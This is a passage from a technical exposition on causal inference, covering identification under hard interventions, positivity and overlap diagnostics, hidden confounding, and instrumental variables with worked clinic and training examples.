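Christiansen and colleagues base most of their results on the assumption that all observationally equivalent models share the same f at *every* point in the support. Agreement at almost every point would be enough for interventions that keep null sets at probability zero, but not for a hard intervention. In the clinic, the rule 2x has no excess error on observational data in either model. Under do(X = 0.4), its excess squared error is 0 in the first model and 5² = 25 in the second. Predicting 3.3, halfway between the two answers, would give an excess of 6.25 in both,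 but no such compromise can limit the error if the spike could have any height.

If every function is a candidate for f, the assumption of Christiansen and colleagues fails for any continuous X, because adding a spike to one candidate always produces another. They note that analysts usually avoid this problem by restricting the candidates, for example to smooth functions.

Monotonicity, the assumption that a higher dose never lowers the average outcome, excludes the spike without requiring continuity. At a point inside an interval of observed doses, f must lie between its left and right limits. In the clinic both limits at 0.4 are 0.8, so f(0.4) is identified. In Gill and Robins's example the limits at ½ are 0 and 1, so the average outcome there is only partially identified.

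Neither restriction is automatically safe. Suppose all the clinic's patients took tablets, with doses spread from just above 0 up to 1. The support includes 0 because it is closed. The continuous version at 0 describes the outcome of taking a tablet with almost no drug in it. But if do(X = 0) means giving no tablet, the outcome may be different, because taking a tablet can itself have an effect.

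### Estimating the response at one dose

Continuity makes f(0.4) identified, but it doesn't guarantee a good estimate from any particular number of records. If we replaced the spike with a continuous bump that is 5 units high at 0.4 and falls to zero within 0.00001 on either side, unlimited data would reveal it. But a sample of 1,000 records would have only about a 2 per cent chance of including even one patient whose dose falls within the bump.

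Estimation therefore needs a stronger assumption about how quickly f can change. A simple estimator averages the outcomes of patients whose doses lie within h of 0.4. If f is smooth, including these neighbours causes a bias roughly proportional to h². Suppose the bias is exactly h². With n records, about 2hn fall in the window, so the variance of the average is about 1/(2hn) and the expected squared error is

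h⁴ + 1/(2hn)

Widening the window increases the first term, and narrowing it increases the second. The sum is smallest at h = (8n)^(−1/5), which makes the typical error proportional to n^(−2/5). With 1,000 records, the best h is about 0.17 and the typical error is about 0.061. With 100,000 records, the best h is about 0.066 and the typical error is about 0.0097, smaller by a factor of 6.3.

The same increase in data would reduce the error tenfold for the average outcome over all the doses patients naturally receive, because every record contributes to that average and the analyst doesn't have to choose a window. If we knew only that f had a bounded slope, the error at a single dose would shrink even more slowly, at the rate n^(−1/3).

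The difference remains when the analyst also has to adjust for recorded patient characteristics L. *Nonparametric methods for doubly robust estimation of continuous treatment effects* (Kennedy et al., 2015) studies the curve θ(x) = E[μ(L, x)], where μ(l, x) is the average outcome among patients with characteristics l and dose x. Under the paper's assumptions, θ(x) is the average outcome if everyone received dose x. *Fast convergence rates for dose-response estimation* (2022) compares continuous treatments with discrete ones. The average effect of a discrete treatment can be estimated with an error of order n^(−1/2) even without a parametric model, if the adjustment is accurate enough, but with a continuous treatment this rate cannot be achieved even for the average outcome at one fixed dose.

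*Continuous Treatment Effects with Surrogate Outcomes* (2024) gives the technical reason, which is that the response at one dose is not "pathwise differentiable", whereas the average of the curve over doses is. Roughly, a quantity is pathwise differentiable if small changes in the distribution of the data have a proportionate, bounded effect on it. The response at a single dose is not, because a change confined to doses very close to it can move the response a lot while barely altering the distribution.

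To estimate the curve, Kennedy et al. use the theory for the well-behaved average over random doses to derive an adjusted outcome for each patient. At each dose x, the mean of these adjusted outcomes equals θ(x) if either of two preliminary models is correct, which is why the method is called doubly robust. They then smooth the adjusted outcomes against dose, giving most weight to records with nearby doses. The adjustment accounts for the recorded characteristics, but the smoothing still involves a choice between bias and variance.

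Later work either keeps the smoothing or replaces it with other assumptions. *Doubly Robust Inference on Causal Derivative Effects for Continuous Treatments* (2025) explains that the usual theory gives no unique answer at a single dose, because the result depends on how the analyst concentrates the treatment distribution around that dose. *Doubly robust pointwise confidence intervals for a monotonic continuous treatment effect curve* (2025) instead builds on earlier estimators that assume the curve is monotone.

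### The objection that no intervention is exact

A pharmacist who aims for a dose of 0.4 will deliver a slightly different amount each time. Because real policies spread the dose over a small range in this way, one might dismiss the spike as a mathematical curiosity.

This solves the identification problem. Suppose the delivered dose is uniform on a window of width w around 0.4. The probability of hitting the spike is zero, so both models predict the same average outcome. More generally, if every set that has probability zero in the records also has probability zero under the intervention, all versions of the conditional mean give the same average outcome. Chen proves a result of this kind for adjustment with recorded covariates. It applies to the window if patients with every combination of covariate values naturally receive doses throughout it. It doesn't apply to an exact dose of 0.4,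 which has probability zero in the records and probability one under the intervention.

Gill and Robins also consider treatment plans in which the delivered dose stays random. For each history, the plan must give probability zero to every set of doses that has probability zero in the records with that history. Their formula then has a unique value without any continuity assumption. Proving that this value is correct was harder and required assumptions about individual events of probability zero. They also point out that the theory concerns the dose actually delivered, which is usually not observed in practice.

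In the structural model used here, the average outcome under the policy is the average of f over the window, so correctness is not a problem. But the records may contain little information about such a small window. The density ratio inside the window is 1/w, which again limits how much a rule's excess error can grow. The table assumes 10,000 records and noise with variance 1.

| Width of the window | Largest growth in excess error | Expected records in the window | Standard error of their average outcome |
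|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 100 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 10 | 0.32 |
| 0 (exact dose) | No limit | 0 | No estimate |

More accurate equipment makes the problem worse, because it narrows the window and leaves fewer relevant records.

The answer can also depend on the dispensing error. In Gill and Robins's example, where the outcome jumps from 0 to 1 at a dose of ½, a dispenser that delivers between 0.495 and 0.505 gives an average outcome of 0.5, and one that delivers between 0.498 and 0.508 gives 0.8. Both policies have well-defined effects, but "give everyone ½" doesn't specify which policy to use. If f is continuous and changes little across these doses, the two policies give nearly the same average outcome.

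Some interventions are exact. A programmer can set a variable in a simulation to exactly 0, and a doctor can give no tablet. With no dispensing error to average over, a forecast from continuous records depends on whether the response at 0 matches the response to very small values.

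## Values and combinations that the data never contain

If the response varies continuously with dose, we can infer the response at one exact dose from patients on nearby doses. We can't do this when the records contain nobody in a whole region of inputs. A policy can put people in such a region even if it uses only recorded values, because it may combine them in new ways.

### The adjustment formula

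Let T be the input that a policy sets, which statisticians usually call the treatment. Let W be the other recorded variables that affect the outcome, called covariates. The outcome is Y := f(T, W) + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and is independent of T and W. T may depend on W, as when doctors consider age in choosing a treatment, but W does not depend on T. There is still no hidden common cause.

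Under do(T = t), everyone has T = t and W keeps its own distribution, so

E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σ_w f(t, w) · P(W = w)

In the records, the average outcome among people with T = t and W = w is f(t, w), because the noise averages to zero in every such group. Substituting this gives the adjustment formula:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σ_w E[Y | T = t, W = w] · P(W = w) = E[E[Y | T = t, W]]

The formula weights each group's average by the group's share of the whole population, whereas the plain average E[Y | T = t] weights it by the group's share of those who had treatment t.

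If nobody in a group ever has treatment t, the group's average is

E[Y · 1(T = t, W = w)] / P(T = t, W = w) = 0/0

The plain average gives that group no weight, so the missing combination doesn't affect it, but the adjustment formula weights the group by P(W = w), so its sum includes an undefined term.

In an invented clinic, half the patients are over 75 and half have kidney disease, independently of age. Doctors give a drug to half the patients in every group except one.

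| Patients | Share of the clinic | Share who get the drug | Recovery with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or under, healthy kidneys | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| 75 or under, kidney disease | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Over 75, healthy kidneys | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Over 75, kidney disease | 25% | 0% | Unknown |

If everyone took the drug, the recovery rate would be 62.5 per cent plus a quarter of the unknown rate, so the records are consistent with any rate from 62.5 to 87.5 per cent. A model in which old age and kidney disease each lower recovery by 10 points predicts 70 per cent for patients with both conditions and 80 per cent overall. Another model that fits the treated patients equally well, but in which the drug is dangerous for patients with both conditions, might predict 10 per cent for that group and 65 per cent overall.

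Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, proves that if patients of some type never start a treatment strategy, the data are consistent with any average outcome under it within the outcome's possible range. For example, patients with a large early weight loss and no side effects may essentially never stop a weight-loss drug after six months. In simulations of this strategy, four models of weight change gave estimates that differed by 0.66 percentage points of weight loss. For patient types that sometimes did stop, a correction based on the probability of stopping reduced the spread to 0.03 points. The correction requires data from patients who stopped, so it cannot resolve the disagreement about types that never stop.

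### Positivity for binary and continuous treatments

Positivity, or overlap, is the condition that excludes undefined terms. For a treatment that people either get (T = 1) or do not (T = 0), it requires

0 < P(T = 1 | W = w) < 1

for all covariate values w, except possibly a set with probability zero. The probability in the middle is the propensity score, e(w). A particular policy may need only half of the condition. As Porter (2011) notes in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, the average outcome if everyone got the treatment requires only e(w) > 0. In the clinic, the effect of giving nobody the drug is identified, because every group includes patients who did not take it.

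*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) states a condition for policies that change each person's dose of a continuous treatment by a rule. At each covariate value, any set of doses with probability zero in the records must also have probability zero under the policy. A hard intervention on a continuous dose always fails this condition, because it gives probability one to a single exact dose, which has probability zero in the records. It can instead meet the condition that (t, w) lies in the joint support of T and W for every w in the support of W. If f is also continuous, its value at each of these pairs is unique, as it was for a single dose.

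A causal graph can show that W is enough to remove confounding, but not whether positivity holds, because the graph doesn't record which combinations of values never occur. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) shows that ignoring positivity leads to wrong conclusions about general identification algorithms, and that published results about one such algorithm fail once the definition of identifiability includes positivity.

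### Common values in missing combinations

Data can include every value of each variable and still lack some combinations of those values, which leaves a gap in the joint support. In the clinic, 37.5 per cent of patients take the drug, half are over 75 and half have kidney disease. Many older patients take the drug, and so do many with kidney disease, but no patient over 75 with kidney disease takes it. An analyst who tabulated the drug against age, and then against kidney disease, would not find this gap.

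A hard intervention tends to produce combinations that the data never contain. The observed input T and covariates W follow P(T | W) · P(W). The intervention sets T to t regardless of W and leaves P(W) unchanged, so it pairs t with every covariate value in the population. For the same reason, fixing one of two nearly equal inputs can move their values far apart.

Suppose patients' ages W are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and doctors choose a dose within 5 milligrams of W/2. The recorded doses run from 5 to 45 milligrams. Only patients aged 40 to 60 ever received 25 milligrams, the middle of that range, so if everyone were given that dose, two thirds of the population would get a dose never recorded at their age. No other fixed dose would reduce that share. For the data to cover the whole population at every recorded dose, each dose would have to occur at every age, making the joint support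 of age and dose a full rectangle.

Koo and colleagues attribute the problem to dimension and correlation. With more treatments and covariates, the data can occupy a narrow part of the joint space even if each variable ranges widely. Correlation narrows that part further, so a smaller change is enough to move a person outside it. In their example, a policy cuts exposure by 30 per cent when there are two normally distributed exposures. The policy moves many people out of the region where the data are dense if the correlation is 0.9, but few if it is 0.2. As with the two nearly equal inputs, the new combinations are still inside the support, so the formula remains valid, but the data provide little help in evaluating it.

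### Which gaps more data can fill

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic from stochastic positivity and relate the distinction to whether an effect is identifiable and whether it is estimable. Dividing the stochastic kind again is useful, according to whether a combination is rare in the population or is missing from a small sample by chance. The table shows how often a covariate group would contain no treated members in each case.

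| Type of gap | Chance that a member gets the treatment | Chance of no treated members among 50 | Chance of none among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural (impossible) | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Practical (rare) | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.7% |
| Chance (a small sample) | 1 in 20 | 8% | Almost 0 |

Collecting more records of the same kind cannot fill a structural gap, but other evidence sometimes can, depending on why the gap exists. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* gives the example of people born without a uterus, who cannot have a hysterectomy. No experiment could reveal the operation's effect on them, because no such effect exists. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke, who are not eligible for clot-dissolving treatment under current guidelines. For these patients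 the effect of treatment is well defined, and a trial, or data from a hospital with different rules, could in principle reveal it.

More data fill a practical gap, but slowly. Among 5,000 people with a 1-in-1,000 chance of treatment, about five are treated. If the noise has variance 1, the standard error of their average outcome is about 0.45. With a 1-in-20 chance, about 250 are treated and the standard error is about 0.06. This is why many methods require strict overlap, meaning that the chance of treatment, e(w), stays between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that ordinary positivity identifies the average effect, but no standard estimator can guarantee an error that shrinks like 1/√n without strict overlap or assumptions about the form of the response.

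Even very large samples may contain too few examples of rare combinations. *Semiparametric efficient estimation of small genetic effects in large-scale population cohorts* tested confidence intervals on simulated data sets of 50,000 and 500,000 people. The larger samples gave better results, but their intervals missed the stated coverage for some effects unless the analysis imposed a positivity threshold of 0.01. Samples of 50,000 were still too small for some effects.

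If nobody in a group of 50 people was treated, the records can't show whether a rule prevented treatment or treatment was just rare. To tell the difference, the analyst has to know how people came to be treated. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* calls positivity the only one of the three usual causal assumptions that can be checked directly. A single treated person does prove that treatment is possible for people like them, but a group with no treated people is much weaker evidence that treatment is impossible.

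### Why many covariates make overlap harder

Twenty yes-or-no covariates define 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 groups. A study of 10,000 people can fill at most 10,000 of them, which is under 1 per cent. If all the groups were equally likely, about 48 pairs of people would share a group. If a coin toss decided treatment, about 24 of those pairs would contain one treated and one untreated person. Positivity holds in this population, since everyone has a propensity score of 0.5, but almost every group in the sample lacks treated people, untreated people or both by chance.

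Real covariates are less evenly spread, so more people would match, but the number of people needed still grows quickly as covariates are added. *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* (Hofstede, 2026) describes a study of a social benefit with seven coarse covariates, such as income in three bands and age in five. Proving that every combination occurs both with and without the benefit would take at least 8,640 people.

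Adding covariates can also reduce overlap in the population itself, which a larger sample can't fix. Suppose half the people get a treatment, and each covariate equals 1 for 60 per cent of the treated and 40 per cent of the untreated, independently within each group. Each 1 multiplies the odds of treatment by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each 0 divides them by 1.5. With one covariate, the propensity score is 0.6 or 0.4. With a hundred, a typical treated person has sixty 1s and forty 0s, so the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, and the covariates together nearly determine who gets the treatment even though each is only mildly unbalanced.

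D'Amour and colleagues prove a general limit on such imbalance. Let p be the number of covariates, and suppose that half the people get the treatment and that the covariates are uncorrelated with variance 1 within each treatment group. Their theorem then says that under strict overlap

average gap between treated and untreated means ≤ √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p

For η = 0.1 the right-hand side is 2.67/√p, which is 0.60 standard deviations for 20 covariates, 0.27 for 100 and 0.08 for 1,000. Strict overlap over many covariates therefore requires the two groups to be nearly balanced on average, much as if the treatment had been randomised. The bound need not shrink if the covariates are highly correlated, because each adds little separate information. Overlap can also hold if treatment depends on only a few of the covariates.

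Analysts add covariates to make the assumption of no hidden confounding more plausible. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that more covariates usually do this but also make overlap less plausible. Adding a covariate V cannot improve overlap, because the propensity score e(w) is the average of e(w, V) among people with W = w. If every e(w, V) lies strictly between 0 and 1, so does e(w), but an e(w) of 0.5 may be the average of scores of 0 and 1. Leaving out a variable that predicts treatment and is otherwise unconnected with the outcome improves overlap without adding confounding, but leaving out a common cause of treatment and outcome brings confounding back.

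Dutch hospitals created an extreme case when they introduced proton therapy for head and neck cancer. In *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026) describe a centre that gave protons only to patients whose predicted risk of swallowing problems was more than 10 percentage points lower with protons than with conventional photon therapy. Under this rule, 93 patients received protons and 207 received photons. Adjusting for every input to the rule would remove the confounding it caused, but every propensity score would be 0 or 1.

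The proposed solution uses 750 patients from before the rule, all treated with photons, to predict how the proton patients would have fared with photons. In synthetic data built to resemble this case, 25 per cent of proton patients had swallowing problems, against a predicted 47 per cent had they received photons. The older records help with this comparison because they include photon patients who would have qualified for protons under the rule. They contain no proton outcomes, so they cannot show what protons would do for the 207 patients whom the rule excluded.

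### Diagnostics and what they miss

Many published studies do not report whether they looked for gaps in their data. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies and found that 54 never mentioned positivity, while 20 reported a check for violations.

The usual check is to estimate the propensity scores and look for values near 0 or 1. How well this works depends on the model used to estimate the scores. In the invented clinic, the true score for patients over 75 with kidney disease is 0. A logistic regression with one term for age and one for kidney disease gives them a score of 0.14, even with unlimited records, because it has no term for the combination.

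Many analysts then weight each treated patient by 1/e(w), so that the treated patients represent the whole population, and look for extreme weights. In a study of hospital tests for respiratory viruses, *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, 626 episodes had an estimated probability below 0.01 of including a heart test, and only three of them included it. Capping the largest weights lowered the estimated rate of positive results from 10.87 to 8.54 per cent, so a few episodes had a large effect on the estimate.

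Large weights cannot reveal the problem when a group has no treated members at all, because nobody in the group can receive one. With the correct scores, every treated patient in the clinic has a weight of 2. The effective sample size, which measures how many equally weighted records would be as informative, then equals the actual number of treated patients, so it does not reveal the problem either. Hofstede proposes a version designed for causal questions but finds that it also misses severe violations. The sum of the weights is more revealing here, because it should roughly equal the number of patients in the clinic but reaches only 75 per cent of it. With the scores from the faulty logistic regression, it reaches 90 per cent, so the shortfall is easier to overlook.

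Another approach is to check whether a forecast requires extrapolation, without using the treatment model. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2006) prove that conclusions depend more on the choice of model when the forecast is farther from the data. Their check uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data points. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes applying this check by testing whether every treated person's covariates lie in the hull of the untreated people's covariates, and vice versa.

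Checking whether a point lies in the hull can miss gaps in the data. If doctors treat only people aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80, a 50-year-old lies inside the hull of the treated, although nobody between 40 and 60 was treated. With many covariates, the check becomes too strict. A combination of yes-or-no values is a corner of a cube, and a corner lies in the hull of other people's values only if one of them has exactly the same combination. In the coin-toss study with twenty covariates, the check would therefore flag more than 99 per cent of people, despite perfect overlap in the population. King and Zeng, replying to critics in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, defend such checks for researchers who are unsure of the correct functional form. That defence is fair, because a flag does show that a forecast depends on a model, though not that the model is wrong.

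In 2006, Wang and others proposed a simulation check that estimates how much bias the gaps cause in a particular method. The analyst fits models for the treatment and the outcome, uses them to generate many artificial data sets, and applies the method to each. Since the true effect in the artificial data is known, the average error estimates the method's bias. Porter, who later studied the check with Maya Petersen and others, tested it on samples of 1,000 with propensity scores from 0.001 to 1 and a true effect of 1. Weighting had a bias of 0.54, and the check's estimates of that bias averaged 0.42. Limiting the estimated propensity scores to between 0.025 and 0.975 made the effect estimates much less variable but doubled the bias to 1.08, and the check detected almost all of it.

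The check did worse on samples of 200 in which the treatment and one covariate had a correlation of 0.95. It found only about a third of the bias in three of the four methods, even with correctly specified models. Porter describes the check's estimate as deliberately optimistic, because the artificial data come from the analyst's own models. In a structural gap, the fitted model's prediction is used as the "true" outcome, so a method that reproduces this prediction will pass even if the prediction is wrong.

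A simulation must generate new treatments for its artificial patients. Shaw (2025) warned in a talk on simulation methods that some designs instead copy each patient's covariates and treatment together. Each set of covariates then always comes with the same treatment, so the simulation itself violates positivity.

### A mutation found in 1 per cent of cases

Porter also applied the simulation check to an analysis of how much two viral mutations reduced the effect of the HIV drug lopinavir. The data covered 401 occasions on which patients began a new drug combination containing lopinavir. The outcome was the change in viral load on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference, and the analysis could adjust for 35 baseline characteristics. One mutation was present in 25 per cent of cases and the other in 1 per cent, or about four cases.

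For the common mutation, weighting gave an effect of 0.66 (standard error 0.15), and a "targeted" method, which combines a treatment model with an outcome model, gave 0.65 (standard error 0.13). The check found almost no bias. The results for the rare mutation were very different. The table compares the usual standard errors with ones from the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the actual records.

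| Method | Limits on propensity scores | Estimated effect | Usual standard error | Bootstrap standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | None | 2.85 | 0.14 | 2.77 |
| Targeted | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Weighting | None | 1.29 | 0.14 | 1.17 |
| Weighting | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 1.12 |

By the usual standard errors, all four estimates are clear evidence that the rare mutation causes resistance. But the simulation check estimated a bias of −0.37 for the targeted method without limits, more than twice that method's usual standard error, and the bootstrap showed that the effect could easily be zero. Porter concludes that the analysis provided essentially no information about the presence, size or direction of the rare mutation's effect.

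## Hidden common causes: wrong predictions inside the observed range

A forecast can be wrong even at an input value with thousands of records around it when the analyst has not recorded a variable that affects both the input and the outcome, such as motivation in the training programme. In the examples about gaps in the data, the analyst had recorded every such variable.

### Two models with the same observational distribution

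Let H, e₁ and e₂ be independent standard normal variables. In model A, the hidden cause H raises both the input and the outcome:

X := H + e₁,  Y := X + 2H + e₂

Model B has no hidden cause. It draws X from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and sets

Y := 2X + noise

where the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 3 and is independent of X.

In model A, X has variance 1 + 1 = 2. Substituting for X gives Y = 3H + e₁ + e₂, so Y has variance 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 and its covariance with X is 3 + 1 = 4. In model B, Y has variance 4 × 2 + 3 = 11 and its covariance with X is 2 × 2 = 4. In both models X and Y are jointly normal with mean 0, so their variances and covariance determine the joint distribution. The models are therefore observationally equivalent.

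Under do(X = 3), the outcome in model A is 3 + 2H + e₂, which averages 3, while the outcome in model B averages 6. The value 3 is in the support of X, about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. A million records would include about 6,000 with X within 0.1 of 3, and their average outcome would be close to 6 under either model. Assuming continuity ruled out the spike at a single dose, but it does not help here because both causal functions, x and 2x, are continuous.

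Other models fit equally well. In one, X has no effect at all:

X := √1.6 · H + noise of variance 0.4,  Y := √10 · H + noise of variance 1

The variances are again 2 and 11 and the covariance is √16 = 4, but the average outcome under do(X = 3) is 0. With a strong enough hidden cause, a model with these variances and covariance exists for any causal slope, positive or negative. Knowing the causal graph would not be enough to determine the effect either. *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) gives two linear models that have the same graph, including the hidden cause, and the same observational distribution, but different effects of X on Y.

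### Why a hard intervention exposes the difference

A regression of Y on X has slope 4/2 = 2. In model A, this slope has two parts:

2 = 1 + 2 × Cov(H, X)/Var(X) = 1 + 2 × ½

The first part is the effect of X, and the second comes from H. Among people with X = 3, H averages 1.5 and adds 3 to the average outcome. As in the training example, setting X for everyone removes its link with H. H then averages 0, but the fitted line still adds 3 for it.

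The table gives the expected squared errors of the regression line and the causal function in model A.

| Policy | Error of 2x (regression) | Error of x (causal function) |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | 3 | 5 |
| Add 1 to everyone's X | 4 | 5 |
| Draw X by lottery from its usual distribution | 7 | 5 |
| Fix X at 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fix X at 3 | 14 | 5 |

The lottery leaves the distribution of X unchanged, so the density ratio is 1 at every value, yet the regression's error rises from 3 to 7. Comparing the inputs before and after the policy would therefore not reveal the error, and reweighting the records would not correct it. Adding 1 to everyone's X raises the error less because people with high H still have higher X than others.

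Validation favours the wrong function here. When two inputs were nearly equal, held-out records could barely distinguish the causal function from its rival. In model A, the regression line has a clearly lower held-out error than the causal function, 3 against 5, and a larger sample only makes validation more certain to select it.

### What the shape of the data can add

Christiansen and colleagues give the linear normal model with a single input as an example in which f is not identified, but note that f can be identified without further variables in some linear models with non-normal variables. *Identifiability of causal effects with multiple causes and a binary outcome* (2019) obtains a similar identification result for yes-or-no outcomes, using a mismatch between normally distributed inputs and a non-normal variable underlying the outcome. Both identification results require the analyst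 to trust assumptions about the form of the model.

Recording more inputs that share the hidden cause may not help. D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, studies a linear normal model with many such inputs. In a numerical example, effects of the opposite sign and effects nearly twice as large fit the data as well as the true effects do. This range need not shrink, relative to the true effects, as the number of inputs grows. D'Amour also proves that if the outcome model is unrestricted, even knowing the joint distribution of the hidden cause and the inputs is not enough to identify the effects of intervening, unless observing and intervening give the same answer.

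### Instrumental variables step by step

If the analyst could record H, the adjustment formula would identify f, given positivity. Assigning X by lottery would also identify f, because it makes X independent of H. With 100 people and the usual spread of X, the estimated slope would have a standard error of about 0.16 in model A, small enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 2.

When neither is possible, an instrumental variable may be available. This is a recorded variable Z that changes X but is otherwise unconnected with Y. Suppose X is hours of job training, Y is later earnings and H is motivation. An agency sends people training vouchers whose values it chooses at random, and Z is the value of a person's voucher, measured from its average. To add Z to model A without changing the distribution of X and Y, we can split e₁ into Z + e₃, where Z and e₃ are independent and each has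 variance ½:

X := Z + H + e₃,  Y := X + 2H + e₂

The method makes three assumptions about the voucher:

- **Relevance:** it affects training hours.
- **Exclusion:** it affects earnings only through training hours.
- **Independence:** it is unrelated to motivation and to everything else that affects earnings.

*Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (Gunsilius, 2018) explains exclusion and independence using a clinical trial in which some patients do not take their assigned treatment. The instrument is the assignment, and X is the treatment actually taken. Placebos prevent the assignment from affecting the outcome except through X (exclusion), and randomisation makes the assignment independent of the patients' characteristics (independence).

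If Y = βX plus other influences, the covariance of both sides with Z is

Cov(Z, Y) = β · Cov(Z, X) + Cov(Z, other influences)

Exclusion and independence make the last term zero. Relevance means that Cov(Z, X) is not zero, so we can divide by it:

β = Cov(Z, Y)/Cov(Z, X)

In model A both covariances are ½, so β = 1. If model B were true and vouchers had the same effect on training, Cov(Z, Y) would be 1 and β would be 2. We can therefore use the voucher records to distinguish two models that fit X and Y equally well.

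Analysts often compute the same ratio by two-stage least squares. They regress training hours on voucher value and use the result to predict each person's hours. These predictions vary only with the voucher, so they are unrelated to motivation. Regressing earnings on the predicted hours then gives β.

The estimate is less precise than the ordinary regression's because it uses only the variation in hours that comes from the vouchers. With 1,000 records from model A, its standard error is about 0.1, compared with 0.04 for the ordinary regression. But the ordinary regression's estimates centre on 2, while the true slope is 1.

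The method fails if the exclusion assumption is wrong. Suppose the voucher letter also lists job vacancies, which raises earnings by 0.5 for each unit of voucher value. The ratio becomes 1 + 0.5/1 = 1.5. If a unit of voucher value raised training by only 0.1 hours, the ratio would be 1 + 0.5/0.1 = 6, so a weak instrument magnifies even a small violation.

Relevance is easy to check in the records, but exclusion and independence are not. Gunsilius proves that when X is continuous and the model's functions are unrestricted, any observed distribution is consistent with a valid instrument, so no data could show that an instrument is invalid. Assuming that the functions are continuous makes some violations detectable in principle.

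A valid instrument also makes it possible to test for confounding. In model A, the residual from the regression line is Y − 2X = H − e₁ + e₂, and its average among people with voucher value Z is −Z. In model B, the average residual is zero for every voucher value. Song and Yuan (2026), in *Testing Exogeneity in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Models*, use this difference to build a test that does not require estimating f. Applied to wages, the test gives evidence that schooling is confounded. However, it assumes the instrument is valid, and an invalid instrument could produce the same pattern.

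### The rank condition

With several inputs, the instruments must move them in enough different proportions. Suppose one voucher raises X₁ and X₂ by one unit each and raises Y by 3. Then the coefficients satisfy b₁ + b₂ = 3, so (3, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3) all fit. As with the two joined light switches, the data don't show how much each input contributes. If another voucher raises X₁ by 1, X₂ by 2 and Y by 4, then b₁ + 2b₂ = 4, and the only solution to both equations is (2, 1). A second voucher that raised both inputs by two units would not have helped, because it would give the first equation doubled.

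In general, let Z be the list of instruments and X the list of inputs, all measured from their means. The true coefficients β satisfy E[Z(Y − Xᵀβ)] = 0. They are the only solution if the rank of the matrix E[ZXᵀ] equals the number of inputs, which requires at least as many instruments as inputs. *Distribution Generalization in Under-identified Causal Models* (Peters, 2022) shows that one instrument for two inputs leaves a line of solutions, as the single voucher did.

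### Completeness

If f may have any shape, there is no fixed list of coefficients to solve for. Suppose instead that the noise averages zero at every value of Z. Averaging Y = f(X) + noise over people with the same Z gives

E[Y | Z = z] = E[f(X) | Z = z]

The data determine the left-hand side and the distribution of X at each z. If another function g also satisfies the equation, the difference δ = f − g satisfies E[δ(X) | Z = z] = 0 for every z. So f is identified exactly when the only such δ is zero. This condition is called completeness, and *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Nonparametric Models* (Newey and Powell, 2003) uses it to characterise identification.

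Suppose training lasts 0, 1 or 2 weeks and there are two kinds of voucher. With the small voucher, the probabilities of the three lengths are ½, ¼ and ¼. With the large one, they are ¼, ¼ and ½. If the causal function takes the values 0, 1 and 2, the average outcomes are 0.75 and 1.25. A function with the values 1, −2 and 3 gives the same averages, so we cannot tell from them whether one week of training helps or harms. Adding a third voucher with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ would distinguish the two functions. Newey (2013) explains in *Nonparametric Instrumental Variables Estimation* that completeness here means that the table of probabilities has rank equal to the number of values of X, so Z must take at least as many values as X.

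Completeness therefore cannot hold if X is continuous and Z takes only a few values. *Iterative Estimation of Nonparametric Regressions with Continuous Endogenous Variables and Discrete Instruments* (2019) studies this case and looks for weaker conditions that can identify f when the noise is fully independent of Z, not just zero on average at each value of Z. If X and Z are jointly normal, completeness reduces to a rank condition on their covariances.

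The table compares what the two versions of the method assume and deliver.

| | Linear f | Unrestricted f |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Uncorrelated with Z | Averages zero at every value of Z |
| Effect of Z on X | Rank condition | Completeness |
| What is identified | The coefficients, and so f everywhere | f, except possibly on a null set of X |

Because of the exception for null sets, a forecast for a hard intervention still needs continuity as well as completeness.

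Completeness is also hard to verify. Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2013) prove in *On the Testability of Identification in Some Nonparametric Models With Endogeneity* that no useful test of it exists under general conditions. Any test that limits how often it wrongly confirms completeness is no more likely than that limit to confirm it when it holds. This is because, as Newey explains, even when completeness holds, some features of f affect E[Y | Z] so little that no finite sample can distinguish the effect from zero. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) reviews tests for restricted versions of the condition. Completeness is still often a plausible assumption, because many standard families of distributions satisfy it, according to *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2020).

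Such small traces also make estimation difficult. When X and Z are standard normal with correlation ρ, averaging over people with the same Z multiplies a linear component of f by ρ and a quadratic component by ρ². In Newey's example, the estimated quadratic coefficient has 1/ρ² times the variance of the linear one. In a well-known study that used quarter of birth as an instrument for schooling, ρ² was 0.00133, which would make the variance about 750 times as large and curvature in the effect of schooling almost impossible to detect. In a study of household spending that used income as the instrument, ρ² was about 0.25, so the variance would be only 4 times as large.

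### Confounding and missing support are separate problems

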